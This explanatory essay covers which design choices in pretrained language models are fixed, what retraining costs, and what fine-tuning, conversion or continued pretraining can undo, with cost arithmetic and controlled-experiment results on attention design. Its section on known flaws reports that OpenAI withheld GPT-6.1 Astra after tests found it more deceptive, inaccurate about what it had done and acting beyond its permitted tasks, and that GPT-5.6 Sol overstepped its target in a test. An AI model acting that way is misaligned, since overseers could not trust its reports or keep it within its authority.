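# Design choices fixed in pretrained AI models, and what fine-tuning, conversion and retraining can undo

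## How a pretrained model is built and when each design choice is fixed

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Chatbots, coding assistants and most other systems now called AI run on one. A model's abilities depend on its weights, billions of numbers that a training algorithm adjusts little by little as the model predicts the text in a huge corpus. This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining. It produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet reliably follow instructions. Post-training, on smaller datasets or on rewards, teaches it to do so.

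Before pretraining, developers must decide how to split text into units, how large the model will be, how its parts connect and which texts it will learn from. Pretraining is expensive, so they normally do it once. If a choice turns out badly, they can accept it, modify the finished model or pretrain a new one. Which option is sensible depends on which part of the model the choice affects.

### One sentence through a model

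A tokenizer is a fixed rule that cuts text into units called tokens. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows that a tokenizer named cl100k_base splits "tiktoken is great!" into the six tokens "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!", with each space attached to the word after it. Developers build the tokenizer before the model, usually by byte-pair encoding. Software starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want. Common English words end up as single tokens. Rare words, and words from languages that the sample barely contains, are split into several tokens.

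Olmo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute publishes the models' data, code and weights. Olmo's tokenizer derives from cl100k_base. The 7-billion-weight versions of Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 both have 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 32 attention heads, according to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). *The COUNT* (2026), which uses the same training code, lists a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, padded to 100,352 rows.

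Each token has a number that identifies one row of a table. That row is the token's embedding, a list of 4,096 learned numbers. Our sentence is now a grid $X$ with six rows and 4,096 columns, and it passes through the 32 layers in turn.

A layer has two parts. Attention lets each position in the text draw on other positions. The layer multiplies $X$ by three learned matrices to get queries, keys and values ($Q = XW_q$, $K = XW_k$, $V = XW_v$). It then computes the following, in the notation that the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence uses in *K2-Horizon* (2026):

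$$Y = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$QK^T$ is a six-by-six grid of scores, one for each pair of positions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a query vector, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive proportions that add up to one, and multiplying by $V$ mixes the positions in those proportions. The model blanks out the scores for later positions, so " is" can draw on "token" but not on " great". The model does this 32 times in parallel, once per head, with vectors of length 128, and a fourth matrix combines the results. It encodes word order by rotating the queries and keys by an angle that grows with the position in the text. A single setting, the RoPE base (for "rotary positional embedding"), controls how fast the angle grows.

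The feed-forward part then passes each position's vector separately through three more matrices. After the last layer, an output matrix turns each vector into 100,352 scores, and softmax turns those into probabilities for the next token. The correct next token after " great" is "!". During pretraining, the algorithm calculates which direction to move each weight to make "!" slightly more probable, moves the weights a little in that direction, and continues with the next batch of text.

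These dimensions determine the model's size. With a feed-forward width of 11,008, each layer has $4 \times 4{,}096^2 + 3 \times 4{,}096 \times 11{,}008$, or about 202 million weights, and 32 layers have 6.48 billion. The embedding table and the output matrix add 411 million each, for a total of 7.30 billion. This matches the figure for Olmo 2 7B in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026).

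### Shape and values

That sum depends only on choices about the model's shape, meaning the vocabulary size, the number of layers, the widths and the type of attention. Anyone with the finished model can read these off. If one of them changes, the old weights tend not to fit the new model. For example, a matrix trained at width 4,096 does not fit into a model of width 5,120.

After pretraining, the selection of documents, their order and the length of training survive only in the values of the weights. Two models with identical dimensions can behave quite differently because one was trained on more Arabic or more computer code. Further training can change these values to anything, so in that sense they are not fixed. But each training step changes a great many weights at once, and later steps change them again, so a developer who regrets using a batch of data cannot simply remove its effect.

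The tokenizer belongs to both kinds. Its vocabulary size sets the number of rows in two matrices, while the content of each row is learned. A new tokenizer of the same size would preserve every dimension but break the model, because the row trained for " great" might now stand for a fragment of Hindi. Context length, the number of tokens a model can take into account at once, is easier to change. With rotary positions, no matrix dimension depends on it, and developers routinely lengthen it after most of the training is over.

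### The stages of development

Developers begin with models small enough to train many times. For K2-Horizon, a family of six models released in November 2026, the team compared three data mixes by training 33 models of 36 million to 1.5 billion weights on each. It used other small runs to choose learning rates and batch sizes. Three of the six models take their depth, width and head counts from Alibaba's Qwen3 models rather than from small runs.

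Developers also build the tokenizer early. The K2 Team trained its own on 25.2 gigabytes of text, nearly a quarter of it Arabic, and added more Python and JSON (a data format) after a first version encoded them inefficiently. The finished tokenizer then limited which data the team used. From a public collection of translated questions and answers in fifteen languages, the team kept only the nine languages that the tokenizer supported.

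The developers then select the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes drawing a pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a cleaned pool of 9 trillion. At this stage, the developers also decide how much of the mix is web text, code, mathematics or scientific papers, and which documents to repeat.

A model's shape is settled when pretraining starts, and developers do not normally change the vocabulary or the number of layers during a run. They can still change the data. The K2 Team started training its largest model before all its data pipelines were ready, and after 7.05 trillion tokens it switched to an updated mix for another 8.05 trillion. It chose the second mix so that the model's overall data mix would match that of its other models.

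Towards the end of base-model training, developers switch to more carefully chosen data and extend the model to longer texts by raising the RoPE base and training on long documents. Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight model went from a context length of 8,192 tokens to about 65,000 this way, after roughly a day of training on 100 billion tokens. *K2-Horizon* describes extending the context from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000 while raising the RoPE base from 500,000 to 10 million. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) lists extensions that used between 20 billion and about 800 billion tokens of training data.

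Post-training fixes how the model answers, how it uses tools and much of its skill at multi-step tasks. It typically combines supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outcomes that a program can check. Developers can try post-training several times. Ettinger and colleagues report that training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, with about 47 days for the base model and 9 for post-training. They did the main pretraining run once, but within the nine days of post-training they ran the fine-tuning at four learning rates and kept the best result. After the release they continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors and published the improved model as Olmo 3.1.

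After releasing an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and modify, a developer can publish a better version but cannot recall the copies people already have. A company that serves a model from its own computers can replace it overnight. Some developers also publish snapshots from earlier in training (380 for the K2-Horizon family), which let outsiders go back to a point before some later choice and continue training from there.

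### Choosing before the effects show

Trial runs solve only part of this problem because small models often behave differently from large ones. Ettinger and colleagues, whose largest data experiments used models of 1 billion weights, point out that models trained with little computing power score no better than chance on many tests of mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, so those scores can't be used to rank them. They instead measured how much probability a small model gave to the correct answer, which can improve well before the model gets anything right.

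The K2 Team chose its data mix based on an extrapolation that contradicted its small-scale trial. At 1.5 billion weights, the mix richest in instruction-style examples averaged 40.5 over 13 benchmarks, and the mix richest in web text averaged 36.6. The team then fitted curves to its small runs and extrapolated them to a model of 31.2 billion weights, which gave 57.4 for the web-heavy mix and 55.1 for the other. Choosing the web-heavy mix may well have been right, but the extrapolation reached about 20 times the size of the largest fitted model and 340 times the largest amount of training text. The production models all descend from the web-heavy mix, so the rejected one was never tested at full scale.

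Some abilities don't show up until a later stage of development, whatever the model's size. The best-documented example is the ability to handle long texts. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026, *Cracks in the Foundation*) pretrained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion weights on the same data with small differences in architecture, then gave them all the same extension to longer texts. Afterwards, the models' scores on a long-text benchmark ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Ordinary benchmark results from before the extension accounted for only 17% of that variation, and results on a short version of the same long-text benchmark accounted for 32%. The differences came from details of attention, such as grouped-query attention and sliding windows, which developers must choose before pretraining. Bertsch and colleagues note that the same difficulty applies to reasoning and agentic behaviour (carrying out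 tasks over many steps), which developers also bring out late.

The same experiments showed that developers can find out which architectures will struggle by running a trial extension early in pretraining. The trial takes a little extra training, and developers need to know in advance which ability added late in training to worry about.

### Four routes to undoing a choice

Undoing a choice here means producing a model that behaves as if its developers had chosen differently. There are four ways to try this, listed here from least to most expensive.

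| Route | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, such as LoRA | Adds a small trained update to chosen matrices | The original weights, which stay frozen, and the shape |
| Full fine-tuning | Any weight may change | The shape |
| Conversion or continued pretraining | Replaces a component such as the tokenizer or the attention, or trains the whole model further on a large amount of text | The rest of the shape and, if it goes well, most of what the model has learned |
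| Retraining | Anything, since pretraining starts again from random weights | Nothing in the old model |

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) updates a model's weights by adding the product of two thin matrices. Like full fine-tuning, it changes the model's behaviour but not its architecture. Of the methods that do change the architecture, conversion needs the least training. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3 7B to work on single bytes instead of tokens, using 39.3 billion tokens of training, less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. Continued pretraining keeps the model's components and changes their weights on a large scale. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes four stages of continued pretraining, the last of which lengthened the models' context.

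The ranking by amount of training required is rough. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest K2-Horizon model used 330 billion tokens, more than eight times as many as the Bolmo conversion needed. But the order usually holds for a given flaw in a given model, and the last two rows differ greatly in how much training they require.

### What "locked in" means

Economists described this situation as being "locked in" long before language models existed. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) asked why typists still use a keyboard layout that took shape in the 1870s, partly to stop the type bars of an early machine from jamming. He found that the layout had become locked in by the mid-1890s for three reasons. Typists' skills had to match their keyboards. Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful, and each new machine made QWERTY skills more useful. Typists also could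 not easily unlearn what they had learned.

A pretrained model's tokenizer is hard to change because the embedding table has to match it, and the computing power spent training the model with that tokenizer can't be recovered. The software and habits that grow up around a popular design also make it harder to change.

None of this makes change impossible. Puffert's *Path Dependence* describes how most of the world's railways came to use a track gauge that George Stephenson had carried over from a coal tramway near Newcastle. Many engineers would choose a broader gauge if starting today, but they do not think the gain would justify the cost of conversion. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued against David that keeping an apparently inferior standard is efficient when replacing it would cost more than it would bring in. They also doubted that QWERTY was much worse than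 its rivals. Puffert accepts much of the argument about costs, but replies that such cases are worth studying because early builders could not foresee what railways would become.

For a model, then, a choice is locked in when changing it would cost so much, compared with the benefit, that developers keep it until the next model. OpenAI left a bug in GPT-3's training data uncorrected for this reason. A choice can also persist without being locked in. Olmo 3 has the same tokenizer as Olmo 2, although its developers pretrained it from scratch and could have switched then at far lower cost. They may simply have been content with it. A locked-in choice can also become worth changing if the cost falls or the benefit grows, as when Britain's Great Western Railway gave up its own gauge in 1892 after more than half a century.

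## What retraining costs and what developers do when they find a flaw

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion weights and learned mostly from web pages. Benchmarks (standard sets of questions with known answers) are often on the web too, so a model can see the questions in training and score well by remembering them. The researchers tried to delete passages from the training data that came from the benchmarks they planned to use, but a bug made their filter fail on long documents such as books, and they found this out too late. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) write in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that retraining "wasn't feasible" because of the cost.

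Instead they measured how much the leftover overlap affected GPT-3's scores. They made a clean version of each benchmark by removing, roughly, every question that shared 13 consecutive words with the training data. If GPT-3 did worse on the clean version than on the full one, it may have memorized answers. The check flagged more than half of the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores barely changed.

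There were some exceptions. The check flagged 45% of the questions in Winograd, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and the score on the rest was 2.6% lower. The researchers then found 132 of the Winograd questions in the training data. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the score fell by three percentage points. The researchers published both results with an asterisk. They left out the results for five other benchmarks because those benchmarks were almost entirely in the training data.

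The comparison isn't fully reliable, because the questions left after cleaning may be harder or easier than those removed. On PIQA, a model 25 times smaller, which could memorise much less, had about as large a drop in score on the clean version as the full model, so the flagged questions may simply have been easier. Retraining one of the smaller GPT-3 models on corrected data would have been a more direct test. The 13-billion-weight version took about 7% as much computation as the full model, but it would also have memorised less, so even that test might not have been conclusive.

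These steps corrected the published scores but did not change the model. That was probably good enough for a flaw that mainly affected the measurements, but it would have helped little if the filter had missed private medical records.

### From model size to dollars

The cost of pretraining depends mainly on the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For a model with $N$ weights and $D$ tokens of training text, a good approximation is

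$$C \approx 6ND$$

The 6 is the number of operations per weight per token. Making a prediction takes two, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The training algorithm then calculates how the error depends on the weights and on the intermediate results passed between layers. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the prediction, which adds four. The rule leaves out the comparisons between positions in attention, which are typically under 10% of the total for GPT-3 and similar models. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, $N$ is the number of weights used per token.

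For a model of 7 billion weights and 140 billion tokens:

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times (1.4 \times 10^{11}) = 5.88 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

Nvidia's H100, a processor that many developers use for training, can do at most $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. It rarely gets near that, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, assume that companies get 15% to 35% of the maximum from the H800, a variant with the same top speed. At 25%, a single H100 would need about 6,600 hours:

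$$\frac{5.88 \times 10^{21}}{9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.25 \times 3600} \approx 6{,}600$$

Bertsch and colleagues used about 170,000 H100-hours to train 26 models, or 6,540 hours each. This matches the estimate partly by luck, because each model got another 10 billion tokens of long documents and most had somewhat more than 7 billion weights. Their processors must therefore have run at about 27% to 30% of the maximum, which is well within the assumed range.

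Denain and Wu put the price of a processor-hour at $1.50 to $3.00, so one of these models costs roughly $10,000 to $20,000 to train. A university group that found a bug in its data could afford to start again. Developers of models for practical use train them on far more text. Training the larger Olmo 3 took 56 days on 1,024 processors, or about 1.4 million processor-hours, which would cost between $2 million and $4 million at the same prices.

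Training GPT-3 took $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about 53 times as much as the 7-billion-weight example. OpenAI used Nvidia V100s, which are much slower than H100s. The same run on H100s would cost roughly $0.5 million to $1 million, so many companies could now afford to fix the bug. They have no reason to, because newer models have long since surpassed GPT-3.

### What the newest models cost

The leading companies seldom publish the cost of a training run, so most figures are outside estimates. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on research computing went to final training runs, which produced the released models. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026, they took total spending from the stock-market filings and calculated the cost of the final runs with the same kind of arithmetic as above.

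| Company | Period | Spending on research computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The percentages are less exact than they look. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%. But by these estimates, final runs were a minority of the spending at all three companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. Epoch AI's final-run estimate for OpenAI also excludes "derisking runs", the trial runs that prepare for the final one.

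A developer who wants to fix a bug like GPT-3's already has the training recipe and only needs to repeat the final run, not the experiments. Retraining should therefore cost much less than developing the model did. Changing the architecture is more expensive because the best learning rate and data mix for the old design may not suit the new one, so the developer would have to rerun at least some of the experiments.

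Even a tenth of these budgets is now a very large sum. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's filing to go public gives a total of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides the money between training and research. As a guess, if its final runs took 10% to 23% of the $5.93 billion, the same share as in the table, they cost $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion in those six months. In the third quarter alone, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

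Individual training runs have also grown. OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation. GPT-5 did not follow this pattern, but Epoch AI expected growth to resume after it. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on more than 100,000 processors at a data centre in Texas, according to InfoCity's Russian-language article *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026). At the prices above, that many processors cost $110 million to $220 million a month, and the newest ones are more expensive.

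### Costs outside the computing bill

A retrained base model also needs new post-training. The developer then has to repeat the safety tests, because the new model has different weights and may fail tests that the old one passed.

Getting the processors for retraining can be harder than paying for them. According to Anthropic's filing, customer demand exceeds its computing capacity, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. A company in that position would have to divert processors from customers or from its next model to do an unplanned training run.

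A developer that retrained a model would also lose time. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. If a developer on a similar schedule repeated a two-month training run to fix a flaw, the corrected model would probably be ready only after the developer had planned to replace it.

Other companies will have built products on the old model. They have written instructions for it, tested their software with it and learned where it goes wrong. A retrained model may lack the flaw but still behave differently in many small ways, any of which can break those products. The developer can reduce the disruption by offering both models for a while, but must then pay to run both.

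### What developers have done about known flaws

Documenting a flaw, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, is the cheapest response. If the flaw is in the model's behaviour, developers can also try to correct it in post-training, or withhold the model until they have. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had intended for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

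The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* mentions that it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. This persistence may be connected to its overstepping, since a model that keeps trying has more chances to overstep. Jain said that anything to do with safety involves a trade-off, but did not mention this one specifically.

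OpenAI withheld the model but expected to use its base for more reinforcement learning and for new models in the GPT-6 series, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. So the company was treating the problem as one that later training could repair. It was still planning research into the root causes. If one of those causes lies in the pretraining data, every model built on that base will start out with it.

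Withholding a model is much easier for a company with something else to sell than it would be for a small developer with only one model. A day after the news about Astra, *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* (Wheatley, 2026) reported on a cheaper model from the same generation.

Developers leave some flaws to be fixed in the next generation of models. Brown and colleagues promised to remove benchmark text more aggressively in future work. More recently, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards it has in public use, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI credits the new model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, so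 the result doesn't show which of them removed the problem. The improvement didn't carry over to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved a few weeks later partly because it overstepped, although the company may have used different tests.

A developer can also stop a pretraining run that goes wrong. This happened on a small scale to Bertsch and colleagues when they tried moving one of the model's normalisation steps (which keep the numbers inside it within a moderate range) and leaving out another. Every such run broke down before reaching 140 billion tokens. At large companies, the cost of abandoned runs is hidden in research spending, where Denain and Wu count models that a company trained but never released. OpenAI paused the training of some of its most capable models in September 2026 to strengthen its safeguards. The pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra, according to InfoCity. It isn't clear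 whether the paused models were still in pretraining.

Public evidence can't show how often developers choose each of these responses. If a company found a bug in its data and never disclosed it, outsiders would see no trace of it, whether or not the company retrained the model before release. We mostly learn about flaws from developers' long technical papers or from people who talk to journalists. Even when we can see that a company kept a design, we seldom know whether it considered changing it. The GPT-3 paper is unusual because it acknowledges the mistake and gives cost as the reason for not fixing it.

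### One generation or many

These choices are arguably not locked in, because the leading developers regularly pretrain new models and can choose differently each time. For example, OpenAI filtered GPT-2's training text down to English because the model was too small to handle much more. Its successor, GPT-3, was over a hundred times larger, and OpenAI allowed more languages in its training text.

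But OpenAI also kept most of GPT-2's architecture and its tokenizer, so a tokenizer built for an English-only model was reused in a more multilingual one. Olmo 3 inherited Olmo 2's tokenizer and its practice of rescaling the queries and keys before attention compares them. This rescaling makes training more stable, but Bertsch and colleagues later found that it hurts performance on long texts. Developers have good reason to be conservative. A design that has already worked in a long training run is less likely to ruin the next one, and changing many things at once makes it hard to tell which one caused a problem.

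One base model can also support several products, as is planned for GPT-6.1 Astra's base. Denain and Wu think the models companies sell privately are probably often public ones with a little extra training. Counting product names therefore overstates how often companies pretrain.

People who build on somebody else's weights can't afford to pretrain at all. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (Batista, Vatai and Wahib, 2026) deals with models that combine two kinds of attention layer. Full-attention layers use the whole preceding text, which is slow when the text is long, and the others use a method that needs less computation. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, for example, 16 of the 64 layers use full attention. The paper describes the number and position of these layers as "frozen into the released weights". Converting the attention afterwards has taken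 other researchers between a few processor-hours and more than 18,000, and Batista and colleagues think it impractical to spend that much computation on every new model.

They therefore leave the weights alone and change how the model runs. In most of the full-attention layers, each new token attends only to the beginning of the text, the most recent part and whichever other passages look most relevant. A search program sets how much text each layer uses, and the search took about 9 to 58 processor-hours per model. A Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion weights then produced new tokens 2.2 times as fast with 256,000 tokens of text, and average accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original. The method slows the models on short texts, and it saves no memory because the whole text must be kept in case any passage becomes relevant later.

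Alibaba can change the layout of its attention layers in its next model. Anyone who has fine-tuned the current model must switch to the new one and repeat the fine-tuning and testing to get that layout. So Alibaba may use a layout for a year while people who use its weights keep it much longer.

### Inertia in how models behave

Post-training mostly determines what a model refuses, how frank it is and whose instructions take priority, so these should be much easier to change. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that set out how their models should behave, and both treat them as provisional. OpenAI writes its document for models up to about three months ahead, and Anthropic expects to revise its own in important ways. Still, these targets could plausibly outlast several generations of base models.

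Developers sometimes keep a flawed target for a model's behaviour partly for organisational reasons. The document that describes the target is a compromise between researchers, lawyers, managers and customers, and reopening it takes a lot of meetings. Companies have fitted their training data and tests to it, and the people who wrote it are proud of it. Users have also seen the existing behaviour in billions of conversations, so its faults are fairly well known, whereas a new version would have unknown ones. A company racing to release the next model will tend to keep the old target, possibly without anyone deciding to.

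Users and customers also resist changes to a model. OpenAI had trouble withdrawing GPT-4o because many people were attached to its manner. A business whose software relies on a model to refuse dangerous requests would have to add its own filter if the next model stopped refusing them. Sometimes this resistance is useful. Once the public expects models to be impartial about politics, a company or government that wants a partisan one has to break a standard people already know about.

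A new model may also inherit behaviour from an older one without anyone choosing it. Developers often have an existing model solve problems, then train a new model on its successful answers. Some experiments suggest that the new model can pick up the old one's goals this way, even when researchers have removed every example of the old model acting on them. Developers can probably train away a narrow habit that somebody has noticed. They may have more trouble with a general attitude, because it may be hard to recognise as inherited.

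Nobody has measured how strong these pressures are, and a company can keep the same target for years without getting the same behaviour from each new model. OpenAI wanted GPT-6.1 Astra to stay within its permissions, for example, but the model did so less reliably than the company required. The pressure from users and customers also applies only to existing uses. Few models yet negotiate with strangers on somebody's behalf, for instance, and there is no settled expectation of how honest they should be when they do. Developers can still choose freely there, and can make later changes easier by preparing training data and tests for more than one option.

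## Experiments that pretrain many models with one design choice changed

To isolate the effect of one design choice, researchers have to pretrain at least two models that are otherwise the same. If one model does worse, the cause is either that choice or random variation. Comparing Llama 3 with Qwen 3 reveals little about any single choice, because the two models also differ in training data, tokenizer and training schedule. Controlled experiments are therefore the strongest evidence about architecture, but few groups can afford to run them at a useful model size.

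Of these experiments, OlmPool bears most directly on whether the effects last. It is a set of 26 models that Bertsch and colleagues pretrained to study how models handle long texts. Each model learned from the same 140 billion tokens in the same order, with the same tokenizer and learning rates. When two designs had matrices of the same size, the researchers usually started those matrices from the same random weights. If a design reduced the number of weights, they widened the feed-forward part to compensate.

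### Four choices about attention

The four choices all come from well-known models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3), and each has a practical benefit.

Query-key normalisation rescales the query and key vectors before attention compares them. A query $q$ becomes

$$\hat{q} = \frac{q}{\text{RMS}(q)}\,\gamma$$

where $\text{RMS}(q)$ is the root mean square of its entries and $\gamma$ is a set of learned multipliers. Olmo 3 does this for all the heads in a layer together, and Qwen 3 does it for each head separately. The rescaling prevents very large scores, which can destabilise training. But a model needs large scores to pick out one position in a long text. Suppose the score of one token is 8 higher than the scores of $n$ others. Softmax then gives it a share of $e^8/(e^8+n)$ of the attention, which is 75% when there are 1,000 other tokens but under 9% when there are 32,000. To keep 75%,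 its lead would have to grow to about 11.5. The learned multipliers could in principle supply this. But when Bertsch and colleagues hid a short passage in long documents, the models with the normalisation all put less attention on it than the models without.

Grouped-query attention reduces the memory a model needs when generating text. The model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. For a model with 32 layers and 32 heads of length 128, they take up about 16 gigabytes for a text of 32,000 tokens, at two bytes per number. Llama 3 and Qwen 3 have 32 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, each shared by four query heads, which cuts the memory to 4 gigabytes.

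Sliding windows also save memory. In Olmo 3, three of every four layers limit each token's attention to the most recent 4,096 tokens, and the fourth covers the whole text.

The last choice is the context length during pretraining. Bertsch and colleagues compared 4,096 tokens with 8,192. Shorter texts make training faster.

After pretraining, the researchers extended every model's context window in the same way. They raised the RoPE base and trained for another 10 billion tokens on texts of about 64,000 tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero. They tested the models mainly on HELMET, a benchmark that includes answering questions about long documents, ranking search results and learning from many examples in the prompt. The scores below are for inputs of 32,000 tokens.

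| Design | Query-key normalisation | Sets of keys and values | Sliding windows | HELMET score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst in the set | Per head | 8 | Yes | 29.9 |
| Like Qwen 3 | Per head | 8 | No | 46.9 |
| Like Olmo 3 (three runs) | Per layer | 32 | Yes | 42.8 to 47.5 |
| Like Llama 3 | None | 8 | No | 52.4 |
| Best in the set | None | 16 | No | 56.4 |

All the models in the table had a pretraining context length of 8,192 tokens. The best one was also slightly larger than the rest, at 8.1 billion weights.

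### How small costs add up

Most of the choices do little harm alone. Pretraining on shorter texts lowered scores by one or two points on average. Adding sliding windows lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model without grouped-query attention, but by about 9 points on average in models with it. In the Llama 3 design, for example, sliding windows reduced the score from 52.4 to 44.8, with the same starting weights.

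Bertsch and colleagues identify normalisation as the most harmful choice. Removing query-key normalisation from the Olmo 3 design, and moving the layer's other normalisation step to its usual place, raised the score by 6 points. Making the opposite changes to the Llama 3 design lowered it by 3.8 points. This effect also seems to depend on the rest of the design. In individual runs that kept the other normalisation step in its usual place, adding query-key normalisation lowered the score by 7.4 points in a model with sliding windows but by only 1.0 in the Llama 3 design.

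The number of these four choices a model included was the best predictor of its score, explaining 67% of the variation, more than a regression that gave each choice its own weight. The researchers think the effects add up because each choice limits what attention can express. Models with all four choices were not clearly worse than models with three, perhaps because some of the choices overlap. For example, a sliding window of 4,096 tokens restricts some layers in the same way that pretraining on texts of 4,096 tokens restricts all of them.

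Random variation accounts for some of these differences. Four pairs of runs differed only in their random starting weights, and the HELMET scores within each pair differed by 1.2, 3.6, 3.9 and 4.5 points. An effect of one or two points could easily be chance, but a drop of 9 points averaged over several comparisons could not. The shared training recipe came from Olmo 3 and could have favoured that design, but the Llama 3 design still did better, so this bias probably doesn't explain the ranking.

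A developer relying on the usual measurements would not have foreseen the problem. As described earlier, ordinary benchmarks predicted long-text scores poorly, and the training loss (the model's average error in predicting the next token) was not much better. It explained 29% of the variation in those scores when measured at the end of pretraining and 6% at the end of the extension to long texts. Most tokens are predictable from the words just before them, so a model can have a low average error while making poor use of distant text.

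### Whether more training closes the gap

Training longer on long texts did not make up for a weaker design in tests by Bertsch and colleagues. They compared three designs, the worst one and those of Olmo 3 and Llama 3, after extensions of 1, 10 and 50 billion tokens. All three improved with more training, but the gaps between them stayed about the same. After 50 billion tokens, the worst design still scored lower than the Llama 3 design had after 1 billion.

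The 50 billion tokens were a large share (26%) of all the text the model had seen in these runs, but some developers have used hundreds of billions of tokens to extend a model. A much longer extension might still close the gap, although there is no evidence in the results that it would.

The researchers also checked whether the difference would fade with longer pretraining. They trained two of the designs for up to 2 trillion tokens and ran a separate extension from each of four points during training. The gap was smaller at 70 billion tokens than later, and stayed fairly constant from 140 billion tokens onward. A different extension method, tried on three designs, gave lower scores but the same ranking of the designs.

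So the disadvantage persists through the training that developers normally do after pretraining. But every extension kept the model's design, including its sliding windows and normalisation, so the experiment can't show whether the model would recover if someone removed the harmful component and trained it further.

### A bias that fine-tuning removed

Some weaknesses that look like limits of the architecture come from the training text, and these can be much easier to change. For example, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, gave models a string of letters and digits and asked for the character just before or just after a given one. In the string "k 7 b 3 m", the character after "b" is "3" and the one before it is "7". Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion weights were consistently better at finding the character after than the one before. They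 were also better at copying a string forwards than backwards.

In theory, both directions should be equally hard for a transformer (described in the first section). According to the theory, a transformer trained on short examples of a task should also succeed on longer ones if the task can be solved in C-RASP, a small programming language that imitates what transformers can compute. Swapping left and right doesn't affect whether a C-RASP program exists for a task, but repetition can. If "b" occurs several times, a program can find the character after its first occurrence but not the one after its last. Similarly, a program can copy a string in which every character is different, but not one with repeated characters.

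The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on each retrieval task and on copying, using strings of up to 100 tokens, and tested it on strings of 101 to 200 tokens. On the tasks with a C-RASP solution, it made no errors, and the difference between left and right largely disappeared. On the tasks without one, accuracy fell on the longer strings in both directions.

The researchers found that some attention heads look up what followed an earlier occurrence of a token, while others look up what came before it. Pretraining on ordinary text, where a model always predicts forwards, had made the first kind stronger. Fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the second kind. When the researchers disabled those heads in the fine-tuned model, its accuracy at backward copying fell to zero, but it could still copy forwards. The pretrained model already had a weak ability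 to copy backwards, and a little fine-tuning was enough to bring it out.

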